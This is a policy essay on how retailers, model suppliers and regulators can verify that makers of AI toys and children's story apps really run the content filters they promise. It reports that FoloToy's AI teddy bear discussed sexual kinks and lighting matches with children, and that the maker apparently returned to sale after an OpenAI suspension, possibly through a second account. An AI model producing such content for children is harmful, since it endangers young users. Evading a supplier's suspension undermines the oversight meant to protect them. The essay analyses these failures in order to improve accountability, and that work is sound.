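Even an outside test of a toy is useful only if it covers what the toy says. In *Toy Sellers Alert*, an Amazon employee (Michelle_Amazon, 2025) told sellers that all children's toys in Amazon's American and Canadian stores would need yearly testing or a document check by an approved testing firm. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026 and had bought six of them on Amazon more than a year after that rule took effect. Toy laboratories normally look for choking hazards, lead and sharp edges, so a plush bunny that explains safe words can pass their tests.

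Amazon could easily afford to do more. In March 2026, a search of its site for "AI toys" returned more than 2,000 results, according to a letter to the FTC released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Many were probably duplicates or ordinary toys, but even if each was a different AI toy, one employee could hold an hour-long conversation with every one in about a year.

A toymaker that Amazon turns away can still sell elsewhere. Fairplay said eBay had not followed Amazon's example. Walmart told Giella it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements, yet its online store had carried Contixo's plush cat until NBC News published its test results. Retailers seem to have relied on the same journalists and campaigners to find the bad toys.

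### Signing up with a model supplier

In a March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, PIRG applied its undercover methods to the model suppliers. Its researchers signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Landymore reports that the first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

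OpenAI replied that it has strict policies for all developers, acts against those that break them, and runs classifiers to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. The test doesn't contradict this. It shows that suppliers give almost anyone access to their models, but it used a simulated teddy bear with no customers, so it can't show how soon a supplier would notice a real toy breaking its policies.

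Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys for sale whose makers claimed to use Gemini. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading models. Some of these claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps sell a toy. Google could still find the advertisements as easily as PIRG did and ask the toymakers for their account numbers.

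Anthropic asks new customers about minors. Most toymakers would probably answer truthfully, even though they could lie, and the supplier would then have a list of the customers who plan to build something for children. PIRG's R.J. Cross told Landymore she would want such a list if she were the supplier.

Such a list would make a supplier's monitoring far more effective. A conversation about bondage may be acceptable in an app for adult novelists, so a classifier that has no information about the product has to let a lot through. If the supplier knows that the account is used for a talking teddy bear, it can treat the same conversation as an emergency. The supplier could also close a toymaker's account for lying at sign-up, without having to argue about what counts as a "reasonable step".

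### How FoloToy returned to sale

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its conversations with Kumma, FoloToy's AI teddy bear, in November 2025, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only the bear, but it then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*.

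But OpenAI was better placed than PIRG to notice the problem, because Kumma's replies came from OpenAI's model. OpenAI told Veltman that it monitors and enforces its rules for "every developer using our API", yet PIRG needed only a few long conversations to find what OpenAI had missed or not acted on. After the suspension, Futurism found several other teddy bears on Amazon whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models, which suggests that OpenAI had dealt with one publicised case without looking for similar ones.

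The Kumma bear was back on sale within two weeks of the suspension, and by December PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. One possible explanation for FoloToy's GPT-5.1 advertising is that the company regained access to OpenAI's models through a second account. If so, the suspension was easy to get around. It may still have made the bear safer by forcing FoloToy to halt sales amid international press coverage just before Christmas, although the bad publicity might have had the same effect without OpenAI's action.

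A supplier that wants its suspensions to last has to know who its customers are. Banks check the identity of a company and its owners before opening an account, and since 2025 OpenAI has required developers to verify themselves with a government document before using some of its models. Extending this requirement to every product for children would be a small burden for the example app's owners, who would have to verify themselves once. A determined toymaker could get a friend or a reseller to sign up instead, but it would then depend on someone else with something to lose.

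### Filters that suppliers switch on

Suppliers can also screen content themselves. Microsoft does this by default for the OpenAI models it offers through Azure, its cloud service. Its filter checks the user's message and the reply, and blocks content of medium or high severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can make the filter stricter, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn it off.

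A default like Microsoft's protects families when a deployer is careless, which is more likely than dishonesty in a company of six. It also lets Microsoft confirm whether the filter was running, because Microsoft knows how each customer has set it and when a fault caused the service to return a reply unfiltered. Microsoft could give the example app's owners a signed statement to publish, saying that the filter had been on since January and that the service had returned, say, 340 replies unfiltered. That would be better evidence of coverage than most parents will ever get, and Microsoft would only have to report what its own systems record.

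However, the statement would cover only Microsoft's filter, and the app's developer might have promised parents more. At its default setting, the filter lets low-severity content through, and Microsoft would know nothing about any text the app added afterwards.

Microsoft's statement would also cover only the replies that came from Microsoft. Suppose the example app saves money at busy times by sending a tenth of its requests to a second supplier, whose filters are off. Then 20,000 replies a day would go unscreened, and Microsoft's statement would still be accurate. An inspector would need a statement from every supplier, as with bills.

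There may be no supplier to ask when a company uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Meta and many Chinese companies publish such models. A toymaker can run one on a rented computer without any default filter, and the model's developer can't see the conversations or cut off access. The company renting out the computer could, but it normally sees only that the machine is in use.

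This makes it less obvious that a supplier should suspend a careless deployer. If the toymaker moves to an open-weight model with weaker training and no filter, children may end up worse off, and the supplier can no longer monitor the product. For a fault that isn't urgent, the supplier might do more good by imposing a strict filter on the account and giving the company a few weeks to fix the rest. But if a toy starts sexual role play with children, the supplier should cut it off at once, even if the toymaker may go elsewhere.

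Suppliers could also give undercover testers the model's unfiltered drafts, which testers can't see on their own. A tester could ask the example app for stories about a child with an invented name, such as Quillamene. The supplier could then look up the drafts that contain the name, and the tester could compare them with the stories that arrived. If ten bad drafts from the chat mode all arrived unchanged, the filter almost certainly wasn't acting on that mode. Even a filter that caught only 54 percent of bad text, as Llama Guard 3 did in one test, would let all ten through about once in 2,400 attempts (0.46¹⁰), if its mistakes were independent. A supplier that normally stores nothing would have to make an exception for requests that contain the agreed name, but it wouldn't need to keep any real child's conversations.

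### Commercial interests and unfair exclusion

Gatekeepers earn money from the companies they inspect, as certifiers do. Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of what users pay inside apps, and the Tech Transparency Project suggests that this may be why they have been lax about nudify apps, which both stores ban. The apps in its January investigation had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the two stores' share was at most about $35 million. By comparison, Apple alone took in more than $100 billion from services in its 2025 financial year. The commissions probably matter less than the burden of careful review, which would require more staff and delay millions of harmless submissions.

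A big gatekeeper can be stricter than a certifier because it depends less on any one company. A certifier with 200 clients would lose noticeable income if one left, but losing a story app would make no noticeable difference to Apple. Pressure to be lenient is more likely when the deployer is large. OpenAI has a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, and would find it much harder to suspend Mattel than FoloToy. Mattel has said that the first products from the partnership won't be for children under 13.

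Amazon gave up some Christmas sales when it removed the toys, but perhaps little else, because California and New York had already passed laws that will ban many of them within three months.

The power to exclude companies without proof can also hurt those that have done nothing wrong. Amazon removed Miko's toys along with Alilo's, even though Miko held a certificate from the privacy programme kidSAFE and PIRG had just named Miko's guardrails the most consistent of the toys it tested. Amazon may have applied a consistent rule by removing every brand it hadn't yet approved, but a parent who read the list of eight brands could easily conclude that all of them had failed a test.

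App stores have been inconsistent too. In October 2025 Apple quickly removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the US government asked it to. In January 2026 Apple left X and Grok in its store while regulators in several countries were investigating the sexualised images Grok had produced. It also restored two of the nudify apps it had removed that month, after their developers submitted new versions. Restoring a repaired app is fair, but outsiders can't tell whether Apple tested the repairs thoroughly.

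A mistaken removal could put the example app out of business. Six salaries depend on subscriptions that come mostly through two stores, and a week off those stores might do more damage than any fine a regulator would impose for the same fault. Gatekeepers could reduce this risk by publishing what they test, telling the company which replies failed, and having someone who wasn't involved in the first decision hear appeals. They should keep the exact prompts secret, or companies will block those and nothing else. That reason doesn't apply to the standard itself, and keeping it secret leaves a small company guessing whether Amazon wants a filter that exists, one that works, or one that checks every reply.

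## Inspection and penalties by regulators

A regulator has to show that a toy's maker broke a law, whereas Amazon can drop the toy without explaining why. American law mostly leaves the owners of a story app to decide whether to filter its replies. But if the example app's owners write "We screen every reply" on their product page and don't do it, they may violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices.

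### When a promise becomes binding

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It has to show that:

1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead customers.
2. The customers were interpreting the claim reasonably.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did.

If replies in the example app's Polish chat mode have never gone through the filter, the claim is false for every Polish reply. A reasonable parent would assume that "every reply" includes the chat mode and the Polish version, since nothing on the page excludes them. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, and this one would likely be material even without that presumption, because the owners wrote it to persuade parents to subscribe. The claim can be deceptive even if nobody lied and none of the company's six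 employees noticed the fault.

The FTC's test can be stricter or more lenient than the literal wording of a promise. The FTC considers the overall impression a page gives, and many parents would take "We screen every reply" to mean that the filter works reasonably well. A company that screens every reply with a filter that catches one bad reply in ten could therefore fail the test. But one unscreened reply in 73 million, though it makes the promise false, would not change any reasonable parent's decision.

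A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. How much evidence it needs depends partly on the harm if the claim is false, the cost of checking, and what experts in the field would consider enough. For a promise to screen every reply, good evidence would be a log of the filter's verdicts that someone had compared with the model supplier's bill. If the owners assumed the filter was running only because an engineer had once installed it, the FTC could allege, without producing an unscreened reply, that the claim was unsupported.

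This rule makes the FTC's job far easier than an undercover tester's. Testers needed about 17,400 probes to detect that 5 percent of replies had skipped the filter, whereas an FTC lawyer can ask the owners what evidence they had when they published the sentence.

Deception law, however, applies only to companies that make claims, so strict enforcement could lead them to promise less. Because FoloToy said nothing about safeguards before the Kumma affair, the FTC had little to call false. The agency can also act against "unfair" practices, even when a company has promised nothing. It must then show a substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits, a test that a frightening bedtime story would rarely meet.

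### Two cases about AI products

Workado sold a program meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as more than 98 percent accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the agency's complaint that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it. The underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, it was right about 53 percent of the time.

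Story apps could easily make the same mistake. A deployer might quote parents an accuracy figure that the filter's vendor measured on adults' conversations with chatbots, without evidence that the filter is as accurate on stories for four-year-olds.

Workado settled without paying a fine. It may now advertise how well its detectors work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence", and according to CyberScoop it must have that evidence each time it makes the claim. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. A similar order against the example app's company would require it to describe its logs next to the claim "We screen every reply", giving parents more information than most badges do.

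The standard for sufficient evidence is less clear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its 2025 client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, expects AI performance claims to require information about how a company trained and tested its model. That is sensible for a claim about a filter's catch rate. For a claim about coverage, the FTC would need delivery records, and no case seems to have settled how complete they must be.

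The case against Cox Media Group is closer to the example app's situation, because it concerned a process that customers couldn't see. From 2023 to mid-2024, Cox and two smaller firms sold local businesses a service called Active Listening. They said its AI used conversations near people's phones, televisions and speakers to identify what they wanted to buy. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that customers received email lists bought from data brokers. A shop owner couldn't tell from such a list how Cox had compiled it, just as a parent can't tell from a harmless story whether a filter checked it.

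The final orders, issued in August 2026, require Cox to pay $880,000 and its two partners $25,000 each. None of the three admitted wrongdoing. As PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) explains, the orders last for two decades, and their rules on evidence would suit a deployer of AI models very well:

- The companies must keep any test or analysis that contradicts one of their claims, and any record that tends to show they broke the order.
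- They must hand over records within ten days of a written request.
- FTC staff may pose as customers without warning.

Under an order like this, FTC staff could use ordinary accounts to collect 300 stories from the example app, then demand the matching log entries. They would have both an undercover tester's access to the live service and an auditor's access to the records, a combination nobody discussed so far has had. But the FTC gets these powers only over a company that it has already caught or that has agreed to settle.

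The FTC can act against small companies, as it did against 1010 Digital Works, a Cox partner with a single owner. It also accused both of Cox's partners of giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive its customers, including sales pitches and misleading answers to customers' questions. A filter vendor might face the same accusation if it falsely told deployers that its product held back every streamed reply until it had checked it.

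Regulators probably won't penalize a model supplier merely for selling access to a toymaker that lies about its filter. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Mondaq, the agency reasoned that the tool had lawful and unlawful uses, and that nobody had shown that any false review it produced was published.

States can enforce their own laws against deception. The case closest to one about published content safeguards is from Texas, where a judge found in September 2026 that TikTok had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act by misleading consumers about its efforts to protect minors from inappropriate content (MLex, *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says*, 2026). The state's attorney general won this point without a trial.

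State cases matter because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop, sometimes obtain refunds, and seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the order. Texas can seek up to $10,000 per violation even for a first deceptive claim.

### Powers to look inside a company

Regulators elsewhere have stronger powers to inspect software than the FTC does, but those powers often don't fit a small story app.

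| Regulator | Does it reach the example app? | Can it test the live service? | Has it acted against small AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC (United States) | Yes | By posing as a customer; its formal demands are for documents, answers and testimony | Yes, over advertising claims |
| Market surveillance authorities (EU) | Yes, but the AI Act gives them little to enforce | Yes, including undercover purchases and unannounced visits | No published case under the AI Act appears to concern a filter |
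| Ofcom (United Kingdom) | Doubtful under the law as passed in 2023 | Yes, it can require a test and watch the results | Yes, over age checks |
| eSafety Commissioner (Australia) | Probably | It can try the product like anyone else; its notices demand written reports | Yes, over child safety at companion chatbot companies |

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The agency could use one to get the example app's filter logs, its contracts and its supplier's bills. If the owners refused, the FTC would have to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also require companies to file reports for a general study when it doesn't suspect them of anything. In 2025 it required OpenAI and six other chatbot companies to report how they test for harmful effects before and after release, and how they enforce their own rules. All seven are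 much bigger than the company behind the example app.

The FTC's resources are limited, and only two of its five seats were filled when it approved the Cox orders. In March 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, that the FTC had issued through its in-house procedure for deceptive advertising cases. The ruling doesn't obviously affect settlements, because companies that settle waive their right to challenge the order, but it may encourage other companies not to settle.

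In the EU, most of the AI Act is enforced by national market surveillance authorities, which also check products such as toasters and toys. EU product law lets them visit a company unannounced, buy products under a false identity and take them apart, and demand access to embedded software. The AI Act allows them to use some of these powers remotely. If a system is high-risk, they can also see its test data and, as a last resort, its source code.

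On paper, no other regulator in the table can inspect more deeply. But a bedtime story app is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act, so switching off its filter might not breach the Act. Consumer protection authorities, which can also make undercover purchases, would handle the false promise. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority took the best-known European action against a companion app when it fined Luka, the maker of the chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks.

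Ofcom has the most suitable power for this problem, because under the Online Safety Act 2023 it can order a company to run a test and let Ofcom's staff watch the results remotely in real time. It could have the example app generate a thousand difficult stories on the live service and watch the filter process each one. But the Act as passed mainly covers search engines, pornography services and services where users share content with each other, and an app that only gives a child stories from a model is none of these. The British government said in February 2026 that it would extend the law to all chatbots.

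Ofcom has pursued small companies that use AI. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a "nudify" website, £50,000 for lacking age checks, and in January 2026 it began investigating Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, over the same duty. A missing age check is much easier to spot than a missing content filter, because anyone who visits a website can see whether it asks for proof of age.

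In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies: Character.AI and the makers of Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. They had to explain how they protect children from sexual content and material about self-harm, or risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, a large sum for the smaller companies. Because each company writes its own answers, it could describe its filter accurately but omit that the filter lets content through unchecked when it is busy. Still, a company takes a greater risk by giving a regulator a false answer than by putting a false sentence on a product page.

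### What the children's privacy cases teach

COPPA is a useful precedent because the FTC has enforced it for 25 years and, unlike the general ban on deception, it allows fines for a first violation.

In September 2025 the FTC brought a case against Apitor, a Chinese company that makes programmable robot toys. Apitor's app required permission to use the phone's location, and a ready-made component in the app let a Chinese analytics company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Apitor was responsible even though another company had written the component. A deployer should expect the same treatment if its vendor causes its content filter to fail.

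Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay it. Apitor still had to change how it handled children's data, and it would owe the full sum if it had misstated its finances. Disney settled its own COPPA case that month for $10 million. A company with six employees is far more like Apitor than Disney, so the maximum fine in a statute is a poor guide to what its owners risk.

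TikTok's case raises doubts about how well court orders work. In 2019 the company that ran its predecessor, Musical.ly, paid $5.7 million for collecting children's data without consent. It also accepted a court order that required it to keep records and report to the government. In 2024 the government sued TikTok and its parent ByteDance, alleging that while the order was in force they had knowingly let children under 13 open ordinary accounts and had often ignored parents' requests to delete data. No court has ruled on the allegations, but if they are true, five years under the order did not prevent these practices.

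The two sides announced a settlement in August 2026. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million once a court cancelled the 2019 decree (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance*, 2026). Constantin points out that the $100 million for ending the supervision was about seventeen times the original penalty (*A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, 2026).

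The judge, George Wu, wrote on 18 September that, without more details, he could not determine that the settlement was "a durable remedy", according to AsiaOne's *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026). Three days later he said he would not end the consent decree just because the government had asked him to (Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*).

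The decree therefore remains in force, with reporting and record-keeping duties until 2029, and the last $100 million isn't due. It is less clear what happens to the other $300 million. PPC Land's *TikTok pays 400 million* (2026), written before the ruling, predicted that the government would keep it whatever the judge decided. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that the judge had rejected the whole settlement, but Reuters' report in AsiaOne and Law360's summary describe only the judge's refusal to end the decree. Nobody appears to have reported a later ruling or publicly confirmed that TikTok paid.

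The evidence offered for ending the supervision was also weak. A TikTok employee swore that the company deletes the data of tens of thousands of suspected under-13 accounts. As PPC Land notes, the filing doesn't show how many children remained on the app or how many of the bans were correct. A log that lists only the replies a filter checked has the same defect.

The FTC's 2022 settlements with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, included a $275 million COPPA penalty and regular independent audits (ComplexDiscovery, *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million*). The TikTok settlement would have imposed no new duties of that kind, according to MLex (2026).

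### When skipping the filter pays

Suppose the example app's owners could save $20,000 a year by switching off the filter. If they care only about money, they will do it unless

p × F > G

where p is the chance that a regulator catches and penalises them, F is the penalty it can actually collect, and G is their gain. A company can't pay more than it has, so F is the smaller of the legal fine and the company's assets. If the law allows a $500,000 fine but the company has only $50,000, then p must exceed 20,000 / 50,000, or 40 percent. Raising the legal fine to $5 million would change nothing.

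| What the company stands to lose | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $20,000 gain |
|---|---|
| $500,000, if it could pay in full | More than 4% |
| $50,000 in assets, plus future business worth $150,000 | More than 10% |
| $50,000 in assets | More than 40% |
| Nothing, because the regulator suspends the penalty | No chance is high enough |

A ban on sales can deter a small company better than a fine. If the company has $50,000 in the bank and its owners expect to earn another $150,000 from the app in the coming years, a ban would cost them three times as much as a fine that emptied the account. Regulators could also make the owners personally liable for the fine, or require a bond, under which an insurer guarantees payment.

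Some laws deliberately weaken the threat of fines for small companies. For most breaches, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for big companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A company with sales of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000, so a gain of €20,000 would be worth the risk unless the chance of being caught exceeded 67 percent. The cap keeps one mistake from destroying a small business, but regulators then have to inspect small businesses more often to deter violations.

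Penalties deter less when inspection is delayed. If the owners pay themselves the savings each year and the regulator inspects only after two years, the gain is $40,000, and the chance of being caught has to exceed 80 percent to deter them. After three years the gain is $60,000, and even certain detection would not deter them. The government took five years to accuse TikTok of breaking its decree.

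Penalising honest companies by mistake also weakens the deterrent against cheating. If the regulator wrongly penalises 5 percent of companies that do run their filters, an honest company faces an expected penalty of $2,500, and the chance of catching cheats has to rise from 40 to 45 percent to keep the deterrent as strong. Undercover tests alone are therefore a poor basis for fines, because a badly run test can easily fail to distinguish a weak filter from a missing one.

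A filter in a children's app is more likely to be off because of a bug than because the owner is deliberately cheating. Fines still have some effect on bugs because they give owners a reason to look for them. A company that would be fined $50,000 if an inspector found the gap first has good reason to spend an afternoon each month comparing its log with its supplier's bill.

### Whom to inspect, and when

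The chance of catching a company at fault is the chance of inspecting it multiplied by the chance that the inspection finds the fault. If inspectors who compare logs with receipts and bills find 95 percent of faults, they need to inspect about 42 percent of companies a year to catch 40 percent of those at fault. For the roughly 6,140 companies under COPPA, that means almost 2,600 inspections a year, or about 52 full-time staff if each inspection takes 40 hours. Inspectors using a method that finds only one fault in ten couldn't reach 40 percent even if they inspected every company.

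A regulator is unlikely to get that many inspectors for story apps and toys, so it has to choose which companies to inspect. Suppose it can carry out 100 inspections a year and has 1,000 deployers to watch. A hundred of them look risky because they serve very young children, have drawn complaints or have recently changed models. Suppose also that 30 percent of these risky deployers are breaking their promises, compared with 5 percent of the other 900.

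If inspectors choose companies purely at random, every company has a 10 percent chance of a visit. The inspectors would find seven or eight offenders, assuming they miss nothing, and would get a fair estimate of how common the problem is. But a company with $50,000 in assets could still profit by cheating, because 10 percent is well below the 40 percent chance needed to deter it.

If the regulator instead inspects all 100 risky companies, it will find about 30 offenders, and all 100 will have good reason to comply. The other 900, including 45 offenders, will soon realise that they are not being inspected. The regulator will also never learn whether it was right about which companies are risky.

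Inspecting both groups seems best. With 80 inspections drawn at random from the risky group and 20 from the rest, the regulator would find about 25 offenders. A risky company would face an 80 percent chance of inspection, which is enough to deter it. The other 20 inspections would deter hardly anyone, but over several years they would show whether the regulator had wrongly classed a group of companies as safe.

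Inspection can also start strictly and relax as a company builds a record. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

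The early stages can rule out only fairly common errors. After 100 cases without a mistake, the true error rate could still be almost 3 percent by the calculation used for undercover tests, and after 500 it could still be 0.6 percent. Those error rates may be acceptable for acne creams, particularly since the system can choose only from a short list of treatments.

The example app would get through 500 replies in under four minutes, so its stages should depend on time:

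1. For the first two weeks, an inspector compares the filter's log with the supplier's list every day, reply by reply, and reads a few hundred stories.
2. For the next three months, the company sends a fingerprint of its log every night, and the inspector makes the same comparison once a month.
3. After that, the inspector checks a few weeks each year, and chooses them only after they have passed.

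The app should return to the first stage whenever its owners change the model or the filter, or when a check fails. Otherwise a company could earn light supervision with a good filter and then replace it with a cheap one. Software can compare every reply with its verdict even in the last stage, so only reading the stories has to rely on small samples.

Utah could impose staged inspection because prescribing medicine requires permission. A story app needs no licence, so unless legislators create a licence requirement, staged inspection would have to come from an order like the one against Cox, or from a gatekeeper such as Apple or Amazon.

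### What companies have to prove under current laws

In the United States, an approved laboratory must test toys for young children before they go on sale, and the manufacturer or importer must certify the results. The manufacturer of a talking bear therefore needs independent evidence that the bear's paint contains no more than 90 parts per million of lead, but it doesn't need any about what the bear says.

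California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws on companion chatbots. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

These duties mostly require the operator to have a safeguard, and the operator doesn't have to show that it ran. The yearly counts of crisis referrals will mean little without the number of conversations that should have led to a referral. The original bill would also have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

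SB 243 lets people who have been harmed sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Lawsuits might be the law's best means of inspection, because a court can order the company to hand over its logs. But a family would first need a reason to sue, and the example app may not count as a companion chatbot. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. A toy that remembers a child and asks about her day fits that description better than a bedtime-story app does.

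New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. Anyone can check the reminders by using the product for a few hours, but the detection procedure is as hard to check from outside as a content filter.

California will go further with toys and pause sales of many that contain companion chatbots from January 2027. Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote SB 243, introduced the measure as a four-year moratorium to give regulators time to develop safety rules. A pause is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to see whether the toy is on sale, and parents don't have to rely on promises that nobody can check. But it also stops sales by toymakers with excellent filters and complete logs. The example app would presumably stay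 on sale because it is software on a phone.

The pause would be most valuable if California used it to decide what a toymaker must show before returning to the market. The state could require a named filter, a log that an inspector can compare with the supplier's records, and a test of the toy's replies in long conversations. Requiring only that toymakers "have content filters" would bring back the present problem.

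Under the EU's new toy safety regulation, manufacturers will have to assess a toy's risks before selling it, including risks to children's mental health from digital toys, and keep the assessment for inspectors. The regulation applies only from August 2030, and an assessment written before the toy goes on sale can't show that its filter was running a year later.

### The burden on small companies

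Many in the industry object that such rules favour big companies. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance without protecting children much. Ambrose is writing about AI platforms in general, but the problem is worse for small ones. If 20 states had different rules and each took 20 hours to study and apply, the example app's company would lose 400 hours, a fifth of one employee's working year, while OpenAI would barely notice the extra work. Some small companies might stop offering children's products, including a few with better safeguards than the companies that stayed.

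The objection is strong against 20 different sets of rules, but much weaker against requiring companies to keep evidence that supports their own promises. Keeping that evidence takes little effort, since a company has to do most of the work of comparing its log with its supplier's bill only once, and an owner who finds even that too much can promise less. Ambrose recommends transparency and safeguards aimed at particular harms, and a rule that companies must be able to support their safety claims fits that advice fairly well.

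The number of children who use a product is a better measure of how much checking it needs than the number of people the company employs, so it makes little sense to set duties by staff size. A company of six can deliver 200,000 replies a day to children, and a disturbing reply is just as bad for a child when the company is small.

Small companies deserve help with the expensive parts of compliance. A regulator could publish a standard log format and a free program for checking it, so that companies don't have to design their own. It could require only companies above a certain number of users to pay for outside testing of their filter's catch rate, and it could waive fines for faults that a company found, reported and fixed before an inspector came. States could also agree to accept the same evidence, so that the example app's owners could prove once that their filter runs and send the same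 file to every regulator that asked.
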